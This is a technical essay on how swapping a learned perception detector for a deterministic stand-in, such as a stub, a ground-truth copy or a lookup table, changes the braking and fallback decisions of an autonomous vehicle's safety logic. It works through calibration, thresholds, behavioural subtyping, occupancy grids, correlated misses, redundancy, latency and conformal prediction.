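# Replacing a Learned Perception Model with a Deterministic Stand-in: What Changes in a Safety Pipeline When the Interface Stays the Same

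## Perception models, stand-ins and the safety logic that depends on them

A perception model is a program, today usually a neural network, that turns raw data from cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a list of objects. Cars, delivery robots and drones use such models. A second, simpler program, the safety logic, uses the list to decide whether the machine should brake, slow down, warn someone or hand over control. The interface between the two programs is the set of names, types and value ranges of the data that passes between them. Any component that matches this interface can replace the perception model, and the rest of the software will still run. Such a replacement is called a stand-in. Engineers use stand-ins constantly, mostly for good reasons, but with one in place the machine may no longer brake at the same moments.

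### A running example

Take a small vehicle whose detector processes a camera image ten times a second. For each object it reports a class ("pedestrian"), a box around the object in the image, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The safety logic then applies three rules:

- If an object in the vehicle's path scores at least 0.9 in three frames running, the vehicle brakes.
- If an object in the path scores between 0.3 and 0.9, the vehicle slows down and calls a fallback, such as a second sensor or a remote operator.
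- If the score is below 0.3, nothing happens.

A single frame under 0.9 resets the count to zero. The third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels a little under three metres in that time.

The numbers are invented, but real safety logic works similarly. In openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai, the planner raises a forward collision warning only when a crash counter exceeds two and the car is not standing still. A programmer explains in a comment in the *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner* that the "counter is only needed because radar is glitchy". The counter is therefore a patch for one particular sensor's errors. The interface does not record that the counter would only add delay if a glitch-free component replaced the radar, or that it would no longer filter out the replacement's glitches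 if they lasted five frames.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, put the dependence into two short equations. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the true set of objects around the vehicle, $\mathcal{OM}$ the list that perception reports, $\mathcal{E}$ the error between them, and $DP$ the driving policy, the part that decides. Then

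$$\mathcal{OM} = \mathcal{W} + \mathcal{E}, \qquad R = DP(\mathcal{W} + \mathcal{E}),$$

where $R$ is the vehicle's response. The error term covers missed detections (a real object not reported), false detections (a reported object that is not there), wrong classes, and wrong positions or sizes. Swapping the perception model leaves $DP$ untouched and changes $\mathcal{E}$, which is half of what determines the response.

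### Confidence scores and calibration

The score comes from the last layer of the network. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation. The network computes an unbounded number $z$, the logit, and a sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1: $\hat{p} = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90. With several classes, a softmax function divides the exponential of each class's logit by the sum of the exponentials for all classes, and the largest result usually serves as the score. This calculation does not ensure that predictions with a score of 0.90 are right nine times in ten.

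Calibration is the property that it does mean that. Of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, a calibrated model gets about 80 right. Formally, for predicted class $\hat{Y}$, true class $Y$ and score $\hat{P}$,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Judging a detector's scores also requires a definition of a correct detection. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) defines the ideal score as the probability that the IoU is at least 0.5, and argues that open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a text prompt names, do not meet this standard. According to *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), such detectors may give the same object a score of 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15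 under another. In the running example, the vehicle slows at the first score but not at the second, and the interface does not include the prompt's wording.

Since no finite sample can check the formula at every value of $p$, the standard measure groups predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between average score and observed accuracy in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin:

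$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin, $n$ the total number of predictions, acc the share that is correct and conf the average score. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) adapted the formula to detectors by replacing accuracy with precision, the share of reported detections that are correct, and by letting the result depend on a box's position and size. A made-up case with 100 detections in three bins shows the calculation.

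| Score range | Detections | Average score | Correct | Precision | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 30 | 0.65 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 20 | 0.35 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The weighted gaps add up to 0.11, which most papers print as 11. This total doesn't show which bins have the largest gaps. Here the largest is in the top bin, which makes the vehicle brake and where one detection in five is false. Another detector could have the same total with a faultless top bin.

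ECE has a more serious limitation: it counts only what the detector reports. A pedestrian the detector misses has no score and enters no bin. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) notes that a detector supplies scores but no direct estimate of whether its boxes cover the real objects. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) makes this point about fire alarms, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes it about thresholds reused after the weather changes.

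*Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) notes that detector scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so the bins between 0.3 and 0.9, where the example vehicle calls its fallback, probably contain the least data.

A detector's calibration also depends on its surrounding code and the images it processes. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, the post-processing steps alone turned underconfident object scores into overconfident ones. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues corrected one detector's scores. Calibration error rose from 12.8 to 14.2 when they fitted the correction with images from a different collection than the test images, and fell to 1.3 when they used images from the same collection.

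### Ranking measures and the operating threshold

Most published comparisons of detectors report how well the scores rank correct detections above wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual measure for detectors is average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each point on the curve is calculated by going further down the list of detections, sorted from highest score to lowest, and computing the precision so far and the recall, which is the share of real objects found so far.

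AUC and AP depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose three detections score 0.95, 0.92 and 0.60, and an engineer applies temperature scaling, a common correction that divides every logit by the same constant, here 1.25. The scores become 0.91, 0.88 and 0.58. Their order is the same, so AUC and AP do not change. But the second object's score has dropped below 0.9, so the example vehicle now slows for that object instead of counting it towards braking.

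Kuzucu and colleagues used a two-parameter correction to cut the calibration error of a detector called Deformable DETR from 12.8 to 0.9, while its AP stayed at 44.1. In their comparison of 14 detectors, UP-DETR and GFL have almost the same AP, 42.9 and 43.0, but their calibration errors are 34.4 and 13.7 on a stricter measure that compares the score with the actual overlap of the boxes. Anyone who replaced one with the other based on AP alone would not expect this difference.

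The safety logic uses an operating threshold, the score above which it treats a detection as real. The running example has two, 0.3 and 0.9. AP cannot help choose them, because it is highest when the detector reports everything, however doubtful. AUC does not determine a threshold either. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a camera check on radar targets that has a single AUC of 0.898 but two defensible thresholds. At 0.025, the deployed value, the check confirms 99.4% of real obstacles, but about a third of its confirmations are false. At 0.080, it balances precision and recall better but misses more real obstacles. Both values would look far too low to someone who read the score as a probability.

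Thresholds differ between detectors even on the same task. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tuned four systems by the same procedure, and two came out at 0.2 and two at 0.15. Wrapper code can add another threshold. In *SpatialBench-UC* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, the code around one detector discards everything below 0.5, so setting a lower threshold later in the pipeline has no effect. In the running example, the same wrapper would cut off the lower third of the fallback range without an error message.

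### What "deterministic" means here

The network that a deterministic stub replaces is usually deterministic too, although the stub's name suggests otherwise. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) treats its three driving networks as fixed functions from image to output, with weights, preprocessing and settings all frozen. The same image gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Exceptions include systems that randomly switch off parts of the network during operation to estimate their uncertainty.

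A frozen network's scores still vary as the images change, unlike a stub's. If a pedestrian steps from sun into shade, or a lamp post hides an arm, the scores over five frames might be 0.93, 0.88, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.94. The second frame resets the count, so the example vehicle slows and calls its fallback, then brakes at the fifth frame. With a stub that reports 1.0 throughout, the vehicle brakes at the third frame, almost three metres sooner at 50 km/h, and never calls the fallback.

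A deterministic stand-in is a fixed rule, constant, table or copy of the true state that lacks the learned model's pattern of errors and spread of scores. Those two differences, not repeatability, distinguish it from the learned model. A perception error model can therefore resemble a frozen network more closely than any constant does, even though it draws random numbers.

### The kinds of stand-in and two relatives

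The first four components below are deterministic stand-ins. The compressed network and the perception error model are related to them, and matter because researchers have measured them far more often.

| Component | How it produces its output | What the example's safety logic receives |
|---|---|---|
| Constant stub | Returns the same list every time, often an empty one | No object ever, or the same object for ever |
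| Ground-truth stand-in | Copies true object positions from the simulator | Every object, an exact box, typically a score of 1.0 |
| Hand-written rule | Applies conditions that a programmer chose, such as the height of a lidar cluster | A few fixed scores, with errors wherever the rule fails |
| Lookup table | Reads a stored answer, for instance by distance and lighting | One score per cell, with jumps at the borders |
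| Compressed network | Runs the learned model with fewer or coarser weights | Varied scores, near the original's but not identical |
| Perception error model | Takes the true scene and adds errors like those of a given system | Varied errors, as realistic as the model behind them |

A stand-in that follows a rule or copies the ground truth has no logit, so if the interface requires a score, a programmer must invent one. Some real interfaces already carry data both with and without scores. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) reports that in openpilot, data on the vehicle ahead include a confidence when they come from the camera but not when they come from the radar.

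Giving every detection from a ground-truth stand-in a confidence score of 1.0, the obvious choice, makes the component look better than it is. Kuzucu and colleagues show that the detection version of ECE is lowest when correct detections score 1 and false ones score 0. The stand-in reports only real objects and scores them all 1, so its calibration error and AP are both perfect, and a monitor that raises an alarm when either figure gets worse would not go off.

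A subtler fault of lookup tables is that they can reproduce a detector's average score without the variation between frames that triggers braking. Suppose a table stores an average score of 0.88 for a pedestrian at 30 metres at dusk. The real detector would exceed 0.9 in many individual frames, and sometimes in the three consecutive frames that the safety logic requires for braking. The table always returns 0.88, so the vehicle will slow down but not brake while the pedestrian stays in that cell.

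A stand-in can combine ground truth with an error model. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts from the simulator's true positions, removes what the vehicle could not see from its position, and adds sensor error even in its baseline runs, so those runs do not represent perfect perception. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses sudden jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias as its main classes of error.

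Whether such additions matter depends on the task. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) reconstructed vehicle paths from detections. Position errors differed significantly from those with real lidar detection, both when the detections were perfect ($p = 7.8 \times 10^{-8}$) and when the simulator dropped them at random ($p = 9.0 \times 10^{-4}$), so adding some errors was not enough to reproduce the effect of the real ones. A learned surrogate showed no significant difference, though this does not prove that its results were equal to those with real detection.

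### Why engineers substitute, in testing and in service

The first reason to use a stand-in is to reduce computation. To test a complete driving system with its real detector, a simulator must render camera images or lidar points in physical detail and then run large networks on them. Piazzoni and colleagues note that this load can keep the simulation from running in real time. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, avoid both steps by using a surrogate. The planner accepts the surrogate's output as it would the detector's because both components produce elements of the same vector space. This compatibility makes the swap easy, but it concerns only the format of the output. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) also presents error models as a way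 to get realism with little computation.

Repeatability is another reason to use a stand-in. Piazzoni and colleagues ran each experiment at least 30 times because their error models were random. With a deterministic stand-in and a deterministic simulator, one run is enough, and a failed test will fail again when rerun. A ground-truth stand-in also helps separate detector faults from faults elsewhere. If the vehicle hits a pedestrian even though the safety logic had the pedestrian's exact position, the detector did not cause the collision. Sometimes a stand-in is the only option because the camera has not arrived, the test server has no graphics processor, or the supplier will not release the network's weights.

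All these reasons apply to testing, where a stand-in hurts nobody directly but can hide failures. With a ground-truth stand-in that always reports 1.0, the example's fallback rule never runs and the three-frame counter never resets halfway. A bug in either could go undetected through any number of simulated kilometres and appear only when the real detector is restored.

In service, a moving vehicle acts on the stand-in's detections, so the stand-in can cause failures. A manufacturer may ship a compressed network to fit a cheaper chip, a fixed rule may take over when a camera fails, or a test stub may stay in the released software by mistake. Use in service needs different evidence from use in simulation. Finding that perfect positions conceal collisions in a simulation does not establish how often a compressed detector will fail on the road. Nor does a compressed detector's good performance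 on the road show that simulating with perfect positions is a fair test.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theoretical arguments can show that two components with the same interface may lead to different decisions, and under which conditions, but not how often. A formal proof can go further and guarantee that a vehicle never collides if perception meets a stated assumption, but the guarantee holds on the road only to the extent that the real detector meets that assumption.

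Simulation can measure the effect on driving itself, including closed-loop effects, where the vehicle's actions change what it perceives next. It provides true positions for comparison, but its results are only as good as the simulator. Laboratory measurements of compressed networks show precisely how much scores and errors change on real recorded images, though many measure only accuracy and don't test how the changes affect a braking rule. Experiments that pass the changed output through the downstream logic measure such effects, but usually for a single system and a narrow task.

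Observations of deployed systems and accident investigations have a realism that the other methods lack, and they can establish that a mismatch between perception and safety logic contributed to actual harm. But they seldom include a paired comparison with the replaced component, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm the substitution caused.

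## Theoretical arguments: what an interface leaves unspecified

Programmers in object-oriented languages faced the question of when one component can safely replace another long before learned detectors. It arises whenever they assign an object of a subtype, a more specific type, to a variable declared to hold a more general one. In 1994, Liskov and Wing, in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, asked what must be true of the subtype for the program to keep working. A compiler checks that the methods have the right names and compatible input and output types, but this catches only a small part of what can go wrong. For example, a stack and a queue can both have methods `put`, which adds an element, and `get`, which removes one, so a compiler could accept either in place of the other. But a stack returns the newest element and a queue the oldest, so a program written for one will probably fail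 with the other.

### Behavioural subtyping

Liskov and Wing therefore propose a stronger condition, the Subtype Requirement. Let $\varphi(x)$ be a property provable about every object $x$ of type $T$. If $S$ is a subtype of $T$, then $\varphi(y)$ must also be true of every object $y$ of type $S$. The proofs may use only the specification of $T$, a written description of what its methods require and guarantee. Leavens and Naumann (2015), in *Behavioral Subtyping, Specification Inheritance, And Modular Reasoning*, proved for a Java-like language that this kind of condition is necessary and sufficient for reasoning about a call from the specification alone, without knowing which subtype's method will run.

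To check the requirement, one goes through a handful of rules. Applied to a detector, they would read roughly as follows:

- The new component must accept every input that the old one accepted. A lookup table with no cell for night images fails this rule.
- Its results must meet every guarantee in the old specification, for instance that all scores lie between 0 and 1.
- Whatever was true in every state must remain true, for instance that no two objects in the list share an identification number.
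- Whatever linked earlier states to later ones must remain true, for instance that an object keeps its number from frame to frame.

A stub that always returns an empty list passes all four, because the rules cover only what the specification contains. Liskov and Wing acknowledge that a weak specification leaves some true properties unprovable. The old detector may have given half-hidden pedestrians a score between 0.3 and 0.9 nearly every time, and the example's fallback may depend on that. If the specification omits that range, a component that scores the same pedestrians 0.1 is still a legitimate subtype.

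Some of the relevant properties are hard to write down in this form, even for a careful author. Liskov and Wing cover safety properties ("nothing bad happens") but not liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). One liveness property is that a visible pedestrian will eventually score 0.9 in three consecutive frames, and without it the vehicle never brakes. Calibration doesn't fit either, because it concerns a whole population of images, so even ten false detections with scores of 0.95 do not violate it. *A Calculus of Inheritance* (2026) quotes a 1988 verdict by Wegner and Zdonik that true behavioural compatibility is "more restrictive than generally supposed".

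The requirement also works in only one direction. In another of Liskov and Wing's examples, a stack is a legitimate subtype of a bag, a collection whose `get` method may return any element it holds. The stack always returns the newest element, which a bag is allowed to do, so any program that is correct for bags is correct for stacks. The reverse doesn't follow, because a programmer who tests only with stacks may come to rely on the order without noticing, and the program will break when it receives a real bag. A ground-truth stand-in is to a detector roughly what the stack is to the bag, since it always gives the best of the permitted answers. Safety logic that was correct for the detector would also be safe with the stand-in, but simulation with the stand-in does not show that the logic is correct for the detector.

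### Thresholds

Where should a threshold be? Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard answer: choose the action with the lower expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is real, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of acting on an object that isn't there, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of failing to act on one that is. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and not acting one of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is therefore at least as good when

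$$p \;\ge\; p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. The example vehicle's braking threshold of 0.9 implies the reverse, that a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a miss. This can be reasonable because the vehicle still slows down and calls a fallback below 0.9, so $C_{\text{miss}}$ is only the extra harm of slowing instead of braking at once. Without the fallback, $C_{\text{miss}}$ would be much higher, and no sensible estimate of the harms would support 0.9.

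The $p$ in the formula is a true probability, so a score can replace it only if the score is calibrated. Suppose a stand-in outputs the original logits divided by 3. Like any temperature scaling, this leaves AUC unchanged. Researchers have measured shrunken logits in compressed networks, but the factor of 3 here is only for simple arithmetic. An old score of 0.97 has a logit of 3.48, which becomes 1.16, so the new score is 0.76.

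The effect on the thresholds is easier to follow in odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and dividing the logit by 3 takes the cube root of the odds. For the new score to reach 0.9, the old odds must have been $9^3 = 729$ to 1, which is a score of 0.9986.

| Rule in the example | Old score that triggered it before | Old score needed after the swap | New threshold that would restore the old decisions |
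|---|---|---|---|
| Count the frame towards braking | 0.9 | 0.9986 | 0.675 |
| Slow down and call the fallback | 0.3 | 0.073 | 0.43 |

The two thresholds move apart. The vehicle hardly ever brakes now, but it slows down and calls the fallback for many objects it used to ignore. An observer might well conclude that it had become more cautious.

The last column of the table shows that a new threshold can restore the old decisions if the ranking of the detections is unchanged. Elkan describes the reverse case, in which naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple kind of statistical model, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but still rank examples correctly. He recommends finding a new threshold by experiment instead of using the theoretical one. If the stand-in also changes the order of the detections, no threshold will restore the old decisions.

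A replacement that was perfectly calibrated on one dataset can still be miscalibrated where it is deployed. Elkan also proves that when only the share of positive cases changes, the correct new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. For example, if a supplier calibrated a detector on a collection in which half of all candidate boxes contained a pedestrian, but only one in ten does on the vehicle's route, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/9. The odds for a score of 0.9 then fall from 9 to 1, so the object is a pedestrian only half the time. The theorem assumes that pedestrians and non-pedestrians each look the same as before, which a change of city or weather would probably violate.

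### Branches that never run

As described above, the fallback rule never runs when a ground-truth stand-in scores every object 1.0. A hand-written rule with only two outcomes, which a programmer might encode as 1 and 0, has the same effect. The compiler cannot detect this because the declared range still includes every value from 0 to 1, but special tests can find the code that never runs.

The thresholds also go untested. If every score is 0 or 1, any braking threshold above 0 and up to 1 leads to the same decisions. A programmer who typed 0.09 instead of 0.9 would see identical results in simulation, and would discover the mistake only when the vehicle ran with the real detector and braked for shadows.

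The missing branch has a different consequence in service, where it removes the fallback for cases in which the detector is unsure. For example, the learned detector would give a score of 0.5 to a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van, so the vehicle would slow down and the second sensor would have a chance to detect them. If a fixed rule has replaced the detector and its conditions aren't met, the score is 0 and the vehicle continues at full speed. The rule cannot report uncertainty, so it never triggers the fallback. Without the fallback, the argument for a braking threshold of 0.9 no longer holds.

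### Evidence that adds up over frames

Many robots combine frames instead of judging each one separately. An occupancy grid, for example, divides the surroundings into cells and stores for each the probability that something is in it. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) traces the idea to a 1989 paper by Elfes and describes what has since become the standard implementation. The program stores the log-odds

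$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

in place of $p$, because Bayes' rule then becomes an addition. For each new observation $z$, as *OHM* (2022) sets out, the program adds the logarithm of how much likelier $z$ is if the cell is occupied than if it is empty:

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} + \ln\frac{P(z \mid \text{occupied})}{P(z \mid \text{empty})}.$$

Suppose the example vehicle used such a sum in place of its three-frame counter, and braked once the accumulated probability reached 0.99. The usual starting probability, according to *ROG-Map* (2023), is 0.5, at which $L = 0$. If the detector's scores are calibrated for that starting probability, a frame with score $s$ adds $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. Braking requires a total of $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$.

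| Score in every frame | Added per frame | Frames until 0.99 | Distance between first and last frame at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 (a score of 0.7 with its logit divided by 3) | 0.28 | 17 | 22 m |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 6 | 7 m |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 | 0 m |
| 1.0 | infinite | 1, and no later frame can revise it | 0 m |

The last row is a different kind of problem. A score of 1.0 adds $\ln(1/0)$, which is infinite, and no finite amount of contrary evidence can reduce an infinite sum, so the cell remains occupied after the pedestrian walks away. If the stand-in later reports 0.0 for the same cell, the program adds plus infinity and minus infinity, which is undefined. Standard floating-point arithmetic then returns NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN exceeds a threshold is false. The vehicle would never brake for that cell again, and it would display no error message.

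Roboticists know about this problem. *Exploration Without Global Consistency Using Local Volume Consolidation* (2019) describes a map that uses probabilities of exactly 0, 0.5 and 1, and needs an extra rule that lets later measurements override earlier ones where the sum is undefined. The more common remedy is to clamp $L$ between fixed upper and lower limits. *Online Mapping and Motion Planning under Uncertainty for Safe Navigation* (2020) does this so that the map doesn't become overconfident and new measurements can still change it. Clamping reduces the effect of a score of 1.0 but doesn't remove it. If the upper limit corresponds to a probability of 0.99, a single false detection scored 1.0 raises the cell to that limit, and it then takes six frames scored 0.3 to bring the probability below 0.5. One such frame would cancel a false detection scored 0.7.

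The addition also assumes that the frames' errors are independent once we know whether the cell is occupied. Ten images taken within one second are nearly identical, so six scores of 0.7 are not six separate pieces of evidence. A programmer who noticed this with the old detector may have scaled the increments down to compensate, and the scaling factor would be another setting that fits only that detector.

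### Misses in a row

Two detectors can miss the same share of frames and still differ in when they miss them. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses three particular frames in a row is $0.1^3 = 0.001$. If it instead misses the next frame 80% of the time after a miss, because whatever hid the pedestrian is still there, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.064$, which is 64 times higher. The overall miss rate is still 10% if a miss follows a successful detection about 2.2% of the time, so both detectors would have the same published recall of 90%.

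The effect on the example vehicle depends on how long one waits, counting from the first frame in which the pedestrian is visible. Every frame without a miss is assumed to score at least 0.9, so three detections in a row cause braking.

| Pattern of misses (10% of frames in each case) | Three given frames all missed | Not yet braking after 3 frames | Not yet braking after 10 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
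| Exactly every tenth frame | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Independent | 0.001 | 27% | 0.5% |
| A miss follows a miss 80% of the time | 0.064 | 14% | 3.6% |

In the first three frames, clustered misses are the least harmful because scattered misses are more likely to interrupt a count of consecutive detections. But after one second, or nearly 14 metres at 50 km/h, the detector with clustered misses has failed to trigger braking seven times as often as the one with independent misses. A stand-in that drops every tenth frame never delays braking past the sixth frame, so anyone using it to imitate "a detector with 90% recall" would see no late stops.

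Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) make the same point about evaluation metrics in *PEM*, though more cautiously than these numbers might suggest. They write that long intervals without a detection "may generate slightly higher safety concerns" than sporadic ones. The size of the difference depends on the downstream rule. Other researchers have fitted chains of this kind to recorded misses, so the 80% could be estimated from data instead of guessed.

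### Redundant channels

Vehicles often have two perception channels, such as a camera and a radar, so that one can catch what the other misses. The probability that both miss the same object is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses}).$$

If each channel misses 1 object in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same object 1 time in a million. If the second channel is a copy of the first, it misses every object the first misses, so both miss 1 in 1,000. With one object per frame and ten frames a second, a joint miss would occur every 28 hours on average with independent channels, but every 100 seconds with copies. Partial dependence is enough to remove most of the benefit. If just 5% of each channel's misses have a common cause and the rest are independent, both miss about 1 object in 20,000, which is about fifty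 times the independent rate.

Two channels can become dependent without anyone intending it. The radar may be missing on the test bench, so an engineer feeds the camera's objects into the radar's input as well. Or two different networks may be too slow for a cheaper chip, so the supplier replaces both with small networks trained to imitate the same large one. Each channel still passes its own tests with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. Only a test that records both channels on the same objects can reveal the dependence.

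When a ground-truth stand-in replaces the perception model in both channels, the channels never miss anything and never disagree, so the code that selects which sensor to use is never tested on a disagreement. That code could be wrong every time real sensors disagree, and tests with the stand-in wouldn't reveal it.

The theory of distributed learning offers a parallel. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) analyses a central server that averages the predictions of language models trained at several sites. Independent rounding errors partly cancel in the average, and adding sites improves the result. However, averaging does not remove a drift in the same direction at all sites, no matter how many there are.

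### Delay

A large network takes time to process an image, while a stand-in that uses a constant or a table of true positions returns its output instantly. If the real detector needs 0.1 seconds, a vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 1.5 metres before its safety logic receives the detection. A simulation with an instant stand-in doesn't account for that distance.

This is a small part of the total stopping distance, but it can make the simulation record a near miss when the vehicle would hit a pedestrian on the road. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 15 metres to stop from 15 m/s. Suppose that in the simulation it stops exactly at the pedestrian's feet. On the road it starts braking 1.5 metres later, so it reaches the pedestrian at $\sqrt{2 \times 7.5 \times 1.5} \approx 4.7$ m/s, or 17 km/h.

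Faster components can cause trouble in service as well. Suppose a compressed network raises the frame rate from ten to twenty per second, but nobody changes the rule about three frames in a row. A reflection that lasts 0.15 seconds used to appear in two frames at most, so the counter filtered it out. It now appears in three, and the vehicle brakes for it. The programmer probably chose three frames because that was long enough to rule out a glitch, but the code doesn't specify a duration.

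### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee. It is popular because it works with any model, however poorly calibrated. But each guarantee applies to only one model, so anyone who replaces a detector needs to know how the guarantee is derived.

Suppose an engineer wants to set the example detector's cut-off so that at least 90% of pedestrians score above it. She runs the detector on 99 recorded pedestrians that were not used in training and gives a score of 0 to any it fails to report. She takes the tenth-lowest score, 0.05, as the cut-off. The vehicle then treats any object that scores at least 0.05 as a possible pedestrian.

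A counting argument justifies this. The next pedestrian's score brings the total to 100. If all 100 pedestrians come from the same population and their order carries no information (statisticians call this exchangeability), the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It falls below the cut-off only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a 10% chance.

The general version uses a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which is large when label $y$ is implausible for input $x$. With $n$ calibration examples and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, one sorts their nonconformity scores and takes as cut-off $\hat q$ the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The output for a new input is the set of all labels that pass:

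$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}, \qquad P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The probability on the right is the coverage, averaged over possible calibration samples as well as future cases. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that two independent calibrations of the same frozen model almost never yield the same cut-off, and that the coverage achieved varies according to a known formula. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the standard deviation of the achieved coverage is about three percentage points.

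If the detector is replaced with an overconfident one whose logits are all 3 times the old ones, a new score of 0.05 corresponds to an old score of 0.27. With the cut-off still at 0.05, every pedestrian who used to score between 0.05 and 0.27 drops out of the set. The formula in the code is unchanged, but the new scores are no longer exchangeable with the 99 old ones. Dubey and Huo note that even a much smaller change, rounding the scores in use but not those in the calibration sample, is enough to void the formal guarantee.

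They also derive a limit on the loss. If $q_A$ is model A's cut-off and model B takes over, then under certain assumptions

$$P\bigl(s_B \le q_A\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha - \varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B, \qquad \varepsilon = f_{\max}\bigl(\overline{\text{KL}} + \sqrt{2\,\overline{\text{KL}}}\bigr).$$

Here $\overline{\text{KL}}$ measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones, and $f_{\max}$ limits the density of scores around any cut-off. The square root makes the guarantee weak. With $f_{\max} = 1$ and a $\overline{\text{KL}}$ of only 0.01 for each model, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 60%. The actual loss was far smaller in Dubey and Huo's synthetic experiments. When they reused one model's cut-off for others trained in the same way, average coverage stayed within 3 percentage points of the target. However, those models were much more similar to each other than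 a neural network is to a hand-written rule.

Recomputing the cut-off restores the guarantee for any model. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) applies the standard proof to networks with some of their weights deleted. The model must be final before anyone looks at the calibration data, and any later change, even to the temperature that scales the logits, means repeating the calibration.

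But the new guarantee may be of little use. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) observes that a poor model can reach its coverage target by returning very large sets. In a task with 14 possible labels, one of Shihab and colleagues' language models still covered the right answer 90% of the time after half its weights were removed, but it returned 11.2 labels on average. Similarly, if the vehicle's stand-in misses at least 10 of the 99 pedestrians, the tenth-lowest score is 0, and the vehicle must treat everything in view as a possible pedestrian. Shihab and colleagues add that a model can meet a 90% target overall while failing a rare group, and pedestrians at dusk might be such a group.

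Recalibration also doesn't help if conditions change afterwards. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for kidney disease. Four met a 90% coverage target on data like those used for calibration, but coverage fell below 30% for all five on patients from another source. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) compared a cut-off shared by four language models with a separate one for each. At a target of 95%, separate cut-offs largely restored coverage for the two most vulnerable models. At 90%, the drop in coverage persisted because the models' behaviour had changed since the calibration round. A similar shift is possible in a vehicle whose new detector makes it brake later, because it will encounter pedestrians at closer range than in the calibration images.

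The worst mistake would be to compute the cut-off with a ground-truth stand-in. All 99 pedestrians would then score 1.0, so the cut-off would be 1.0, and a real detector's scores will almost never reach it.

### What the arguments cannot show

All of these derivations start from an assumed number. Dividing the logits by 3 is disastrous for a threshold of 0.9, but dividing them by 1.05 raises the old score needed for braking only to 0.91, which might make no difference on any recorded drive. If a miss follows a miss 15% of the time instead of 80%, the probability of three misses in a row is about 0.002, and the independent model isn't far off. The real values for a given pair of components must be measured, as must how often and how strongly each effect occurs.

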